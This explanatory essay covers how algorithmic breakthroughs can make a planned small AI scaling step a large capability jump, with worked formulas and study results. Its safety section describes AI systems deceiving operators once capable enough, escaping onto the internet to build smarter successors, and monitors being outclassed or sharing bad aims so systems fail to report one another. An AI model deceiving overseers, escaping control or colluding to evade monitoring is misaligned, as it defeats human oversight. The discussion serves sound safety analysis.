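# Algorithmic breakthroughs that turn a planned small AI scaling step into a large jump

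## Staged scaling and what counts as a jump

Staged scaling is an approach to AI development in which a company raises the capability of its models in limited steps, testing and safeguarding each model before taking the next step. A company can plan the size of a step in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. But a better algorithm or a new kind of training can get far more capability from the same number of operations, so that a step planned as small produces a model much more capable than any the company has tested.

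In late 2026, the leading companies were openly discussing versions of the idea. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), chief scientist of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, proposed that developers agree on common limits and commit not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to a stated standard. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, replied within two weeks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's own data and described drawbacks of the measure OpenAI favoured. Much of the exchange concerns how to measure the size of a step, which depends on how companies train their models.

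### The two stages of training

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of text one token at a time. Tokens are words or fragments of words. At each point the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that does come next. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has not yet been trained to answer questions or carry out a job. Pachocki describes pretraining as training a predictor or, equivalently, a compressor, because text that a model predicts well takes up less space when stored with the model's help. In his account, most other techniques in modern AI harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

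The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader or an automatic check scores the attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Kaplan says companies use this method to teach models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless assistants. Reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards the model for reaching correct results after working through a problem at length.

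Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, writes that pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets the model access that knowledge, and the harness, the software that surrounds the model and connects it to tools, lets the model apply it. A company can improve any of these without changing the others. For example, OpenAI made o1 and o3 by adding large amounts of reinforcement learning to a pretrained model instead of pretraining a bigger one, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*.

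### Three ways to measure a step

A company can calculate training compute in advance from the number of chips and the length of the run. But training compute measures only the input, and better algorithms or data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, therefore also uses "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency.

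Pretraining loss measures what comes out of the first stage. It is the average error of a base model in predicting held-out text, meaning text kept out of its training, and lower is better. Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". One does the same for every token in the test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages:

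loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A probability of 0.4 adds 0.92 to the sum, and 0.5 adds 0.69. Researchers also call the result log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss.

A loss figure means little without knowing what text it was measured on. OpenAI's published figures cover 13 models, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, note that the test text came from the company's own codebase. Comparisons between companies are also complicated by differences in how they split text into tokens, as Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* on the day OpenAI published. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token, so an unadjusted comparison would put Anthropic's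 models much closer to any fixed limit. Developers can correct for this difference. Loss also doesn't measure the effects of the second stage of training. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, and objects to it only as the sole basis for a limit.

A capabilities index measures the finished model. Companies test models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, but a single benchmark stops being informative once the best models score near 100 percent. Epoch AI's *Overview* of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) describes how the index joins 41 benchmarks into one scale that outlasts each of them. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and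 a slope a, and relates them by one formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score rises around that point, so the same progress can look gradual or abrupt. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult but have different slopes. A model that moves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

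Epoch AI sets the scale of its index by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. By Epoch's estimate, when the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a person would need. The twenty points between those two models would then be four doublings, or a factor of sixteen. Epoch fits the index to benchmark scores alone, with no assumptions about compute or release dates, so the index can show a jump that compute figures would miss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, lists detecting rapid accelerations as one of its uses.

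An index can still mislead, because developers can tune models to well-known benchmarks and a specialised model can score low overall while being very capable in its own field. *General capability* compares the ECI to IQ and argues that modelling assumptions determine the intervals on both scales, so equal differences in score may not reflect equal differences in ability. Anthropic's internal version, the AECI, adds many private benchmarks, and according to *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the group's work, its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

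### Why developers would take small steps

Suppose a company has studied one model closely. It knows how the model tends to fail, and has built monitors and seen them catch those failures. If the next model is only slightly stronger, most of that knowledge should still apply. The old tests still measure roughly the right abilities, and safeguards that had some margin still work. A failure that gets past them should do limited damage, so the company can find and fix the cause before scaling further.

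Small steps also help with supervision. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* sets out the argument that each AI system will be only slightly better than its predecessors, including those used to monitor it. A large step would leave the monitors outclassed. A reply in the same discussion describes a problem that small steps do not solve. If the usual way of building these systems gives them bad aims, the monitors have bad aims too, and eventually people may be unable to rely on most of the systems in use to report or stop the rest. The replier concedes that gradual progress gives more warning, since some of the weaker systems would presumably misbehave early.

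Even a step that goes to plan can produce abilities that the tests don't cover. Pachocki, in a passage that Davidmanheim reproduces, expects further transformative abilities once OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be and adds that "we may not be testing for them today". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, said of OpenAI's graph that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). A company that controls the size of its steps in compute or loss therefore controls the abilities only indirectly. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* advises developers to watch the speed of improvement during training, to stop and audit when it is unusually fast, and to take particular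 care when scaling up a new architecture or training set-up.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky explains why he worries about the size of a step in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, an essay on artificial general intelligence. Engineers normally learn by trying, failing and trying again. Yudkowsky argues that alignment, the work of giving an AI system aims that are safe for people, permits this only up to a certain level of ability. Above that level, he argues, a misaligned system would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from the mistake. The "first critical try" is the first time anyone operates a system at such a level. One of the essay's examples is a system that could get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the computers it breaks into.

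Yudkowsky grants that developers can first gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, but he doubts that it will carry over to stronger ones. A more intelligent system has options that a weaker one lacked, so it may have problems that were absent at the safe level or that an earlier patch had suppressed. His main example is deception. A system must be capable enough to see the point of behaving well to mislead its operators, so tests on less capable systems will not find this behaviour. He guesses that deception may be about the median problem in order of appearance, in which case half of a superintelligence's alignment problems would first appear after deception does.

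*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) draws a comparison with a space probe that lost contact after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that a valve leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours, which collected in the feed lines over eleven months in vacuum and exploded when the engine restarted. The fault developed under flight conditions, when no engineer could reach the valve.

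Suppose the critical level lies three planned steps ahead. A company that keeps to its plan can study two more models below that level, each a chance to see a new kind of failure while it is still survivable. If a single step covers the distance of three, the company loses both chances. It may not notice the jump, and may handle the new model with the precautions it uses for a routine test. Nobody knows where the critical level lies or has shown that it is a sharp line, so a company cannot simply plan to stop a safe distance short of it.

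*What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* ("FOOM" is slang for runaway self-improvement) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who agrees that the first critical try has to succeed but holds that earlier experiments and failures do teach something about alignment. On this gradualist view, people learn to control a system somewhat below the critical level, use it to help them control the next, more capable one, and repeat the process.

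The two sides disagree about how much we can learn about a stronger system from a weaker one. Large steps are, in a sense, a bigger problem for gradualists than for Yudkowsky, because the gradualist plan relies on having a tested system only slightly weaker than each new one. Yudkowsky thinks even a small step may lead to conditions that no test has covered, and that a large step makes this problem worse.

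### Jumps in compute, in ability and in danger

A jump is a step that turns out much larger than its developer planned. People use the word in three senses. A jump in effective compute means that a training run achieves a result that would have taken far more operations with the old methods. A jump in measured ability means that the model scores far higher on a capabilities index than its predecessor. A jump in danger means that the harm a model could do, through its own misbehaviour or someone's misuse, rises beyond what existing safeguards can contain.

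OpenAI's models of 2024 and 2025 show how these come apart. GPT-4o and the later o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, yet Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that their capability scores were 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Ability jumped, and effective compute did not, so long as one judges effective compute by pretraining loss. (Someone who judged it by the index would count the same event as a jump in both, so the choice of yardstick matters.)

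GPT-4.5, by contrast, took another tenfold increase in pretraining scale, by the Oxford account, and its loss fell from about 0.90 to 0.876. In Kaplan's figures it scored 137, twelve points below o3. It was a real improvement on GPT-4o, but less than half as large as o3's, which came with no improvement in loss. A rule based only on pretraining would have flagged GPT-4.5, the weaker of the two models.

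A model can become more dangerous without changing. If o3 were given passwords to a company's servers and permission to run overnight without supervision, it could do more harm, though its compute and index score would stay the same. Yudkowsky's list of critical systems includes cases that depend on what people have authorised a system to do as well as on how intelligent it is. Ability can also rise without a matching rise in danger. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the index, a large gain in ability, but OpenAI could still release it, observe its faults and replace it with later models.

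A small or steady gain in ability can also bring a large gain in danger if it crosses a threshold. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Its IQ is still below 25 after five years, but reaches 219 two years later. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* makes a similar argument from history: Einstein was somewhat better than other leading physicists at seeing deep connections, and accomplished far more. A commenter there objects that whoever is slightly ahead of everyone else makes the discoveries that remain, so the example says little about absolute ability. That objection is less reassuring to a developer, because safeguards also depend on relative ability, and a model slightly better than its monitors may get past all of them.

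A company that scales in stages can choose in advance how much compute to use, but it can measure ability only once it has a model to test, and it can estimate danger only from what its tests cover. How far can a step exceed its plan before those tests and safeguards no longer cover it?

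## How an efficiency gain multiplies a training run

A scaling step can be larger than planned when a company improves its training method and increases its compute at the same time, because the two effects multiply. To predict the size of the step, the company has to express the better method in the same unit as the extra compute.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

The usual unit is the compute-equivalent gain, which Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced to compare techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to use a web browser. Different techniques raised scores on different benchmarks, and five more points on a mathematics test may be worth more or less than five on a reading test. So they asked how much extra training compute would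 have brought the same improvement:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C by the old method.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute C and the new technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to match the second model.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the improved model performs as well as an ordinary model trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5×.

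Often nobody has trained the larger, old-style model that the third step calls for, so researchers can give only a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a fairly small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outscored GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so Davidson and colleagues put the gain on those benchmarks at more than 20×.

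The answer depends heavily on the benchmark. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, had a gain of over 3,900× on following instructions, over 130× on some other language tasks, and none at all on many more. A company that wants to know how large a step it is about to take therefore needs a broad measure, such as pretraining loss or a capabilities index. (Even those can disagree, as they did about GPT-4o and o3.)

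The compute-equivalent gain over some reference method is the factor that turns training compute into effective compute. Suppose a company trained its last tested model with compute C₁ and a gain of G₁, and plans to train the next with C₂ and G₂. The size of the step is then:

step = (C₂ × G₂) / (C₁ × G₁)

An improvement that the company already used in its last tested model appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction, so it cancels out. Only methods introduced since that model make the step larger.

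Suppose the company plans to double its compute, and shortly before the run its researchers find a method that is 5× as efficient as the one they used last time. The step is now 2 × 5 = 10×. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so this one run is equivalent to more than three planned steps.

The effect on pretraining loss is easy to estimate. Part of the loss is irreducible, because no model could predict every word that people write. The rest, the reducible loss, falls as compute rises, roughly according to a power law:

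reducible loss = A × C^(−α)

Here A is a constant and the exponent α determines how fast the loss falls. If α is 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration, doubling the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, a fall of about 3.4 percent. A tenfold step multiplies it by 0.891, a fall of about 10.9 percent. Real exponents vary with the data and the training set-up. One study of small models found an exponent of 0.093, which would make the two falls 6.2 and 19.3 percent. With either exponent, the company gets about three times the improvement it planned for.

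### Gains that grow with scale

So far the gain has been 5× regardless of the size of the run. In Epoch AI's graph of ability against training compute, a better method of this kind shifts the whole line to the left, parallel to the old one. But a better method may also make the line steeper, so the gap between the old and new lines widens as compute grows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method with a gain of 2× at 10^15 FLOP and 1000× at 10^25.

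A simple formula describes gains of this kind:

G(C) = g × (C / C₀)^b

A company measures the gain g in a trial run with compute C₀, and b determines how quickly the gain changes with compute. The gain is the same at every scale if b is zero and shrinks as compute rises if b is negative.

Suppose a company measures a gain of 2× in a trial at 10^18 FLOP, and the exponent b is 0.15. A run at 10^25 FLOP uses ten million times as much compute, and ten million to the power 0.15 is about 11, so the gain there is about 22×. This result is very sensitive to b: the gain would be about 4.5× if b were 0.05, and about 112× if b were 0.25. The company can't estimate b from a single trial. It needs trials at several scales, and even then it has to assume that the trend continues.

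The formula follows from the power law for loss. Suppose the reducible loss falls with exponent α under the old method and a larger exponent α′ under the new one. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the old method's compute gives b = α′/α − 1. If the old exponent is 0.05, the new one only has to be 0.0575 for b to be 0.15. Over a hundredfold range of trial runs, that difference would change the ratio of the two methods' reducible losses by about 3.5 percent, which is easy to miss among the ordinary variation between runs. Over the seven orders of magnitude from trial to full run, it multiplies the efficiency gain by eleven.

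Suppose the company now uses this method for a planned doubling of compute, from 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Its trial showed a 2× efficiency gain, so it expects a step of 2 × 2 = 4×. But the gain at the new scale is about 25×, which makes the step about 50×. The next doubling will be a step of about 2.2× (2^1.15), much closer to plan, because the company's last tested model will already use the method.

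The surprise is also larger if the discovery comes late. If the company had adopted the same method at 10^22 FLOP, the gain would have been about 8×, and the rest would have come gradually over later runs. Forethought gives the example of a method that gives 3× if someone finds it today but might give 100× if they find it after years of growth in compute.

### What experiments have found

An earlier statistical analysis of hundreds of published models estimated that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain that estimate by training models with and without particular innovations and measuring the difference.

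The starting point was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a leading design for language models before 2017. An LSTM reads text in order and carries a memory forward. The Transformer instead processes all the tokens of a passage at once and lets each one draw directly on those before it. Nearly all of today's large language models are Transformers.

In the first set of experiments, the researchers took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), changed one component at a time, and recorded how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes affected the compute needed by less than 2×. Moving from the old LSTM to a modern Transformer with all the improvements reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Adding rough figures from other studies for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and the "mixture of experts" design described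 below brings the total gain to about 76×, far short of 22,000×.

The second set of experiments explains much of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs of many sizes, up to about 20 million parameters, and Transformers up to about 29 million, then fitted a power law to each family. The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9× at a fairly high loss and 29× at a lower one, and it would have been about 77× at the scale of leading models in 2017. With these exponents, the formula above gives a b of about 0.39, so each tenfold increase in a Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. A Transformer without four later refinements had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one's, which suggests that those refinements help by a roughly constant factor.

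Gundlach and colleagues found another scale-dependent gain in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into a larger model. In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed in the Chinchilla paper that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from a formula rather than by training models, assuming that the newer rule is right and that developers had followed the older one. The formula gives a gain of about 1.2× at 10^20 FLOP and 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22, the compute level they use for 2023. The older rule came from small experiments, at scales where the mistake made little difference.

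The estimated total efficiency gain, extrapolated to 2023, is about 3,360×. Replacing LSTMs with Transformers contributes 352×, rebalancing model size and data contributes 3.7×, and everything else counted contributes about 2.6×. Because the gains multiply, their shares are calculated from logarithms, and the first two account for 88 percent of the total. A company that had kept training at small scale throughout the period would have seen little of this progress.

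The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Epoch AI objects that the experiments went no higher than about 10^18 FLOP, so the figures for large models depend on extrapolating across several orders of magnitude. In the paper's own checks, making the gap between the two exponents 25 percent smaller or larger, with the curves still matching the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP, moved the extrapolated total to anywhere from 485× to 35,860×. The paper also warns that better tuning might have helped the LSTMs, since few researchers have studied how to scale them.

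Gundlach and colleagues may understate how much gains depend on scale, because they treat the gain from mixture-of-experts models as a constant 2×, a figure taken from earlier studies. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them, so a developer can add parameters without adding many operations per token. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), which draws on more than 300 trained models, reports a gain of over 7× for a model with 17.5 billion parameters, compared with an equivalent that sends every token through the whole network. Forethought cites another study that estimates 20× at 10^20 FLOP. The two studies give different sizes for the gain, but in both it grows with compute.

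#### The choice of baseline

An efficiency gain is always relative to some older method, and Gundlach and colleagues show how much the choice matters. They imagine a company that trains a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each with more compute than the last, and never changes its method. Measured against LSTMs, its efficiency appears to grow by about 63 percent a year, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. Measured against ordinary Transformers, it grows by nothing, since they take the mixture-of-experts gain to be constant. (If that gain also rises with compute, the second figure would be above zero, but the two baselines would still disagree.)

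For staged scaling, the natural baseline is the method the company used for its last tested model. Against an older baseline, the company would appear to gain efficiency every time it used more compute, even when it had discovered nothing. A rate of progress measured against LSTMs is also a poor guide to how much efficiency a company that already trains Transformers will gain from the next discovery.

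#### Small gains and apparent losses

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested the difference between the two kinds of gain more directly. They divided innovations into "compute-independent" ones, which should help at any scale, and "compute-dependent" ones, which should help mainly in large runs. They then trained small language models at two sizes with nanoGPT, a simple public program for training GPT-style models. They trained each version for 50,000 steps and calculated the gain from how many steps the modified model took to match the unmodified model's final loss. If the modified model never reached that loss, they measured how many steps the unmodified model had taken to reach the modified model's best loss.

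| Change to the model | Expected type | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps internal values in a steady range) | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary embeddings (encode the position of each token) | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention (uses the chip's memory more efficiently) | Independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
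| All three together | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention (shares some calculations to save memory) | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention (each token draws on only some earlier ones) | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

A figure below 1 means the change made training less efficient. At the smaller size, sparse attention roughly doubled the compute needed to reach a given loss. A team that tried it only at that size would have had good reason to drop it. At the larger size the penalty almost disappeared, which fits the idea that sparse attention helps more as models grow.

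This is weak evidence about large runs. The two sizes differ by little more than a factor of two, and neither compute-dependent method has a listed gain above 1 at either size. The listed gain for sparse attention at the larger size is also hard to reconcile with the method of calculation, because sparse attention finished with a lower loss than the unmodified model, 3.418 against 3.542, which should have produced a gain above 1. The combined gain of the "compute-independent" changes fell by almost half, despite their name.

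When an efficiency gain shrinks with scale, the scaling step is smaller than small trials suggest. Forethought mentions research which found that filtering out poor training text helps small models, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Patel and Han (2026) suggest in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that this is because a small model has limited capacity, so its developers must choose its training text carefully, while a large model can absorb poor text along with the good.

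Patel and Han's own experiment compared public training methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025, using runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. It found a gain of 12.0× from better data and 3.7× from better methods. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that a change of architecture mattered most, because Gundlach and colleagues did not test datasets. The Transformer was also already standard by 2019, so Patel and Han's comparison leaves out its advantage over the LSTM. They measured performance on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than loss, and say that their runs were probably too small to show many scale-dependent gains.

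#### Adding several gains together

When a company adopts several improvements at once, multiplying their separate gains can overstate the combined gain. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, multiplying would have predicted a 21.7× gain for the move from LSTM to modern Transformer, nearly three times the 7.9× they measured. They suggest that removing one modern component from a design built around it lowers efficiency by more than that component contributed to the overall progress.

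Patel and Han's figures show a similar shortfall. Multiplying their gains of 12.0× and 3.7× gives about 44×, but when they compared the 2019 method and data directly with those of 2025, the gain was 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. The shortfall was small in the nanoGPT experiments, where the three compute-independent changes should have given 3.65× at the smaller size but gave 3.48×.

A company will tend to overestimate its next step if it multiplies together gains it measured separately, and will underestimate it if it assumes that a gain that grows with scale will stay as small as it was in trials. These errors may partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to be the same size. Testing the complete new method at several scales would be safer.

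### When no single multiplier exists

If the new method has a steeper scaling curve, its efficiency gain changes with scale, so a figure such as "5×" is incomplete without the amount of compute at which it applies. The company can still ask what the gain will be at the compute it plans to use. That question has no answer if the new method reaches a level of performance that the old one could not reach with any amount of compute.

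Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found this in reinforcement learning for reasoning. In a study that used more than 400,000 hours of chip time, they trained models on mathematics problems by various methods and tracked the share of test problems that each model solved. They found that an S-shaped curve describes the results well:

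share solved = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the share the model solved at the start, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible improvement, and B determines how steep the curve is. A is the ceiling, which the model approaches with more training but never passes.

Many common refinements mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling, and a compute-equivalent gain describes these reasonably well. Other changes moved the ceiling. For example, the program that generated the model's attempts and the program that trained it computed slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. When Khatri and colleagues calculated the model's last layer more precisely in both programs, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. According to their fitted curves, no amount of compute would bring the original version to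 0.55.

In a simplified example, the gain rises sharply near the old ceiling. Both versions start from zero, with C_mid and B equal to 1, and differ only in their ceilings of 0.52 and 0.61. With one unit of compute, the new version has a gain of about 1.4×. With three units the gain is 2.4×, and with five it is 8.7×. At about 5.8 units the new version solves 52 percent of the problems, which is the old version's ceiling, and the gain becomes infinite. A trial with one unit would have made the change look minor.

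The same study found that some methods that look better with little compute are worse with a lot. Their gain starts above 1 and falls below it as compute grows, so the company could not rely on a single figure even to decide whether to adopt such a method.

Some innovations keep a large run from failing. As models and computer clusters grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory, or become too slow to be practical. Patel and Han argue that better model design has been valuable more for removing such obstacles than for reducing the compute needed for a given result. Such an innovation may show almost no gain in a small run, which would have worked anyway. In a large run, there may be nothing to compare it with, because the old method can't finish.

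Some efficiency gains produce no jump in the strongest models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97 percent of the original model's performance with about 3 percent of its training compute, a compute-equivalent gain of more than thirtyfold. But Epoch AI points out that a developer can't use distillation with the full compute budget to get a correspondingly stronger model, because the method needs a larger model to learn from. Multiplying the compute of the company's largest planned run by thirty would therefore greatly overstate the step.

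The most extreme case would be a new paradigm, a way of building AI that makes far better use of each increase in compute. If doubling compute under the new paradigm improved a model as much as a thousandfold increase does today, a tenfold increase, or 3.3 doublings, would be worth about a ten-billionfold increase under the old methods. That is more than a decade of progress at the pace of the early 2020s, even though effective compute measured against the new paradigm's own first model would have risen only tenfold.

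The argument that effective compute must have risen enormously, because any gain in ability counts as a gain in effective compute by definition, holds only if the old methods would reach the same ability with enough compute. If they would level off first, the equivalent amount of compute is infinite. Even if they would reach it, nobody could run them with ten billion times the compute to check.

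## The size of past advances and the warning given by small trials

A company cannot tell from an average rate of progress how large its next step could be. Suppose training methods become 10× as efficient over a year. That could come from about thirteen gains of 1.2× each, roughly one a month, or from a single gain of 10×. A company that tests its models whenever effective compute doubles could run a test after every fourth small gain. With the single large gain, effective compute would double three times before the company had a new model to test.

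*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that every leading company regularly discovers ways to get more from its compute. He puts many of these gains at about 1.2×, some at about 2×, and an occasional one at about 10×. Combined with a planned doubling of compute, they would produce steps of 2.4×, 4× and 20×.

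### A few large advances or many small ones

In computer science generally, a few large advances account for much of the progress. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace the history of 113 families of algorithms, each a set of different ways to solve the same problem. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement if it reduced the rate at which the work grows with the size of the problem. On average, a family had only 1.44 such improvements after its first algorithm. About half the families barely improved at all, while 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year. By contrast, computer chips got faster fairly smoothly over the same decades.

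The size of those advances depended on the size of the problem. For finding a point's nearest neighbour in a dataset, the total improvement was 15-fold with a hundred data points and about four-million-fold with a hundred million. The scale-dependent gains in AI training follow a similar pattern.

Unlike language model training, these algorithms solve exactly defined problems and guarantee the right answer. Sherry and Thompson's definition of an improvement also leaves out the many small speed-ups programmers make between major discoveries, so progress looks more uneven than it would have to users.

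The record for language models is shorter, but it is also uneven. Josephson puts the Transformer's gain at 10–50× at large scale. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounted for 72 percent of the measured progress, counted in logarithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, estimates that all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than 10×, or about 30 percent a year. (That leaves out the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data.)

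Reasoning models may be a second advance as large as the Transformer. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an August 2025 analysis which found that they were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks. Two cases are too few to estimate how often such advances occur. Companies also keep many methods secret, so the public record may be missing some of the 10× gains that Amodei mentions.

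### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. It measured each jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the previous rate of progress. If a record had been rising by two units a year and one invention raised it by 200, the jump counted as 100 years of progress.

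Researchers examined 38 trends, including the height of buildings, the speed of messages across the Atlantic and the power of explosives. Ten events clearly put progress more than a century ahead of the earlier trend. Nuclear weapons, for example, were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit weight of explosive. Because the researchers deliberately picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, the frequency of jumps they found is a loose upper limit for similar technologies.

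Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a jump of even ten years' worth of progress. The trends were the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in an image-recognition contest. A neural network called AlexNet won that contest in 2012 by a margin that drew many researchers to neural networks, but there were only two earlier years of results to compare it with.

This offers only limited reassurance about staged scaling, because AI progresses so much in a year. At 3× a year, ten years of progress is a gain of about 59,000×. A 10× gain is only about two years of progress, so AI Impacts would not have counted it, but it would take a company through more than three planned doublings.

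### How fast software improves

Researchers use "software progress" to mean the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability, whether from better algorithms or better data. A 2024 statistical analysis of published models produced a widely used estimate of about 3× a year, as well as the estimate of a 22,000× gain between 2012 and 2023.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker reached the same figure in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2–6×, citing a 2024 study. Several other recent estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combined its capability scores with training compute and release dates, and focused on the models with the most efficient methods of their time. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracked the least compute that any model needed to reach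 each level of ability.

| Source | Gain per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical analysis of published models (2024) | 3× (range 1.5–64×) | Pretraining |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2–6× | Algorithmic efficiency, from a 2024 study |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) | 9× (range 3–40×) | Models with the most efficient methods |
| MIRI (2025) | 60× under one weighting | Catching up with a level already reached |
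| Epoch AI (February 2026) | 10× (range 2–50×) | A researcher's best guess for all training |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026) | About 1.3× | The core learning algorithm after the Transformer |

Some of the disagreement is about what to count. The essay that gives the lowest figure also describes a large fall in the cost of training, using the example of nanochat, a small public model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73, a 600-fold reduction in seven years. The essay's rough breakdown is 6× from cheaper hardware, 8× from better data, 5× from better learning algorithms and 2.5× from running the same calculations more efficiently.

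Improvements in how much of the chips' power is used are easy to count twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the difficulty of connecting them reduces the share of their power it can use from 60 to 40 percent. If its engineers then bring the share back up to 60 percent, training becomes 1.5× as efficient, but anyone who has already counted the full power of the new chips should not count this gain as well. According to the essay, Amodei's own estimate of about 4× a year probably includes some gains of this kind.

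The data are also poor, because companies often keep their training compute secret and few benchmarks stay useful for long enough to show a trend. Epoch AI gives an extreme example of how an estimate can go wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after another company's Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the compute. Treating that difference as one month of progress implies a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million×, per year. A more likely explanation is that the two companies had different methods all along. Many estimates assume that every company has equally good software at any given time, and one critic calculated that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than such an estimate suggests.

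Tadepalli found in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) that existing estimates still differed by an order of magnitude. Tadepalli modelled whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress with no additional chips or people. They did so in 49 percent of simulations. The share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest.

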